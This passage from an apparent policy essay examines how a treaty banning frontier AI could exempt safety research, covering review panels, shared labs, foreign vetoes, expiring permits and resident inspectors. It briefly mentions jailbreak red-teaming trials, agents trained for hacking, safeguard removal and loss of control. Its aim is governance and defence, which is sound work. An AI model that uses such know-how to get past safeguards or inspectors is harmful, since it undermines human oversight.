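A panel reviewing AI projects could similarly ask whether a weaker model could answer the research question, why the study needed so many agents, whether the laboratory had followed its plan, and what it had published. A laboratory that said it was studying refusals but used most of its computing power to improve an agent's hacking would struggle to answer. Honest researchers would lose some freedom to explore, since they often cannot say in advance what they are looking for. They might also have good reasons not to publish, for example if a paper would show readers how to remove an agent's safeguards.

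The main weakness is that the process is slow. Australia brought its case in 2010 and won it almost four years later, and Japan went on whaling in the meantime. A state with an exempt AI laboratory might need only days or weeks to break out of the ban, so a panel would have to review projects before they began and have inspectors watch them afterwards. The panel would also need authority that the International Court of Justice lacks. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China does not accept it either. An AI treaty would have to explicitly bind both countries to the panel's decisions.

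### Supplying the benefit from a shared facility

Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered non-nuclear countries the benefits of civil nuclear explosions without giving them the explosives. In an AI version, an international laboratory would keep the agents and the chips. Its staff would run experiments proposed by national researchers, who would receive only the results. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a small version of this. Officials of the new international body would test models at its own facilities or at monitored data centers, and governments might receive a summary but would not get access to one another's models.

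The arrangement would work well for a scientist who only needs to know how often an agent ignores an instruction. Finding out why it does so requires examining the weights, and the scientist would probably have to move to the laboratory. The findings could also be dangerous. A method that keeps an agent reliable through a week-long task would help a government that wanted agents for hacking. This was less of a problem under Article V, because an explosion destroys the device and the customer is left with only the excavation.

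In 1946 the United States made a more ambitious proposal for nuclear energy, under which only an international authority could run uranium plants. Its advisers had concluded that inspectors could not police national plants, because a plant for making bombs looks like one for making fuel. Under the proposal, any national plant would be a violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge what it was for. The same reasoning applies to laboratories that build AI agents. But the Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were in place.

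The American advisers had also suggested spreading the plants among many countries, so that no government could gain too much by seizing those on its territory. This would work badly for AI, because a country that seized any copy of a model would get the whole model, whereas seizing one of ten uranium plants would give it only about a tenth of the capacity. It would be safer to keep the weights in one place or to divide them between sites in rival countries, though a divided model would run slowly.

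Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines a global AI development project as a possible condition for relaxing a ban. He thinks it would reduce racing between companies and let governments balance progress against safety. But it might need more cooperation than states have ever managed, and it could become powerful compared with any single member. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the ban in force by refusing. A laboratory confined to safety research would be smaller and less threatening, but whoever controlled it would still hold some of the world's most capable models.

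Countries would also have to keep wanting what the shared laboratory offered. Article V ran into trouble because demand for what it offered did not last. Demand for AI safety research is more likely to last, but if researchers had to wait months to use the laboratory, their governments would start asking for national ones.

### Foreign approval before each project

Existing treaties mostly let other governments learn about exempt work but not stop it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each country approves its own Schedule 1 sites and then notifies the OPCW. Members of the whaling commission had to submit their research permits to its scientific committee, which could only comment. The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions let observers measure a large blast but not forbid it.

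Scher and colleagues would go much further, placing American and Chinese inspectors wherever anyone wanted to carry out a training run above 10²² operations. Both would have to approve the run in writing before it began, and either could refuse or demand changes. A laboratory in a third country, such as Britain, would also need permission from both governments.

The number of governments with a veto strongly affects how much research would be approved. If each government independently refused one project in five, 64 percent of projects would pass with two governments, but only 11 percent with ten. A government might also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a trade dispute or a wish to slow down a rival. The laboratory would also have to show its methods to foreign officials, who could use them at home. A country would therefore probably propose only research it was willing to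 let the other side learn from. That would be acceptable for much safety work, but it would exclude most defensive research on a rival's agents.

Approval covers only the projects that a government declares, so a treaty also needs a way to find undeclared ones. The draft's inspection rules are weaker than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft allows surprise inspections of suspected sites, but its executive council has to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Either could also reject individual inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. That rule remains untested, but it prevents the accused country from stopping an inspection alone.

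Permanent inspectors could help ensure that laboratories keep to the research they were approved to do. Scher's methods for monitoring declared organizations include full-time auditors and advance review of research plans. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An inspector who worked in an AI laboratory every day could notice when an approved study of refusals turned into a project to build an AI that is better at hacking, a change that someone visiting twice a year would probably miss.

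### Exemptions that expire

A permit could also expire on a fixed date unless other governments voted to renew it, so a laboratory would have to show what it had learned before continuing. In the whaling case, the lack of an end date counted against Japan because it suggested that the hunt itself was the goal.

Finke rates time limits for the ban itself highly on precedent and on verifiability, because anyone can check the date. He rates them poorly on accuracy, because the date may arrive before the danger has passed. He also warns that companies would use the final months to prepare for the ban's end and that lobbyists would concentrate on the renewal decision. He recommends an initial period of five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the ban's restrictions. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the ban for two years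 or end it.

A time limit is safer on the research exemption than on the ban itself. If governments deadlock over renewing the exemption, the laboratory has to close, whereas a deadlock over renewing the ban could leave everyone free to build the forbidden system. But an expiring exemption also lets any government with a veto easily stop research it dislikes.

Expiry of the exemption would do nothing about copies of the weights, since nobody can prove that a laboratory has deleted them all. It would have more effect on staff and unpublished methods, the parts of a reserve that deteriorate fastest when work stops. Safety research would also suffer, because experienced people would leave for more secure jobs and studies that follow agents over several years might never finish.

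Governments could also renew permits out of habit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. That was a good result for a ban, but an exemption extended indefinitely would lose the benefit of an end date. Governments could guard against this by requiring a new application with new aims, so that nobody could renew a project merely because it already existed.

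A laboratory's permit should also expire when its state leaves the treaty. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, about the time the fastest frontier data center so far took to build, so that members could respond to an outsider who was catching up. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice and would make the departing state disable its large groups of AI chips or place them under the council's control. Either period is much longer than the breakout time of a state with a strong agent in an exempt laboratory. If the laboratory could stay open until the last day, the state could spend the notice period preparing. Ending the permit on the day of the notice, while inspectors are still on site, would make this harder.

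### The case for and against any exemption

People who want no exemption can argue that each of these limits leaves gaps a government could exploit. A complete ban would also be easier for insiders to understand. An engineer whose manager asked her to build an agent would know the request was illegal, and she could report it without judging its purpose. Scher expects that if frontier AI research were made a crime, the effort devoted to it would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this estimate speculative. An exemption would probably weaken that effect by keeping part of the work respectable.

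The opposing case is that a ban without exemptions could never safely end. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that making progress safe again might take decades of dedicated research, and it lists "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt. If the law forbids that research, governments will eventually have to choose between keeping the ban forever and lifting it without knowing much more than when they imposed it.

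How much research a strict ban would stop depends on what it forbids. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, researchers could learn a good deal from existing models without an exemption for new training. Finke describes several research programs whose success might justify relaxing a ban. One aims to identify all the concepts that a model uses to produce an answer. Another pays people to try to get harmful answers from a model. In one trial, testers spent about 3,000 hours without getting harmful answers to all ten test questions, but after the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Work like this needs a capable model but not necessarily a new one. A ban on possessing such models, which the Sanders-Casar bill may include, would do much more damage to this research.

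Research on existing models may not be enough, however. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in more advanced systems, when people could not recover from a failure. If they are right, research on today's agents will miss the most important problems, but building stronger agents to study those problems would create the danger that the ban is meant to prevent. The case for an exemption to train new models depends largely on doubting that lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones, and anyone who has that doubt must decide whether any laboratory could be secure enough for the work.

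Those who would accept an exemption disagree about who should run the laboratory. The argument for allowing only international facilities is that a national laboratory gives its government a capability in reserve, even if the staff are honest. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risks of loss of control, war and a harmful permanent concentration of power as high for an American national project. That rating is for a race to dominate AI, so it applies only partly to a safety laboratory with 100 chips. But other governments might find it hard to tell when such a laboratory was becoming part of a race.

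The argument for national facilities is that states will refuse anything else. All the declared sites for Schedule 1 chemicals belong to individual countries, and the 1946 plan for international control of nuclear energy failed. Finke thinks a treaty that leaves governments too little control over their own affairs makes violations more likely. A government that had to send its best researchers to a foreign laboratory might secretly keep a few at home, and other states would have no right to inspect their work.

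These precedents are weaker than they look, because they come from governments that did not believe a rival's laboratory could destroy everyone. States that agreed to stop building more powerful AI would presumably fear it much more than they do now, and might accept controls they would reject today. A possible compromise is to station resident foreign inspectors in national laboratories, and the draft by Scher and colleagues already comes close to this for training runs.

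The order in which governments act may matter as much as the kind of laboratory they choose. They could at first let researchers study existing models but not train new ones, then permit a few larger projects once inspectors had shown that they could keep weights from leaving a building. Starting with a broad exemption and narrowing it later would be harder, because each laboratory would by then have staff, funding and a government that relied on it.
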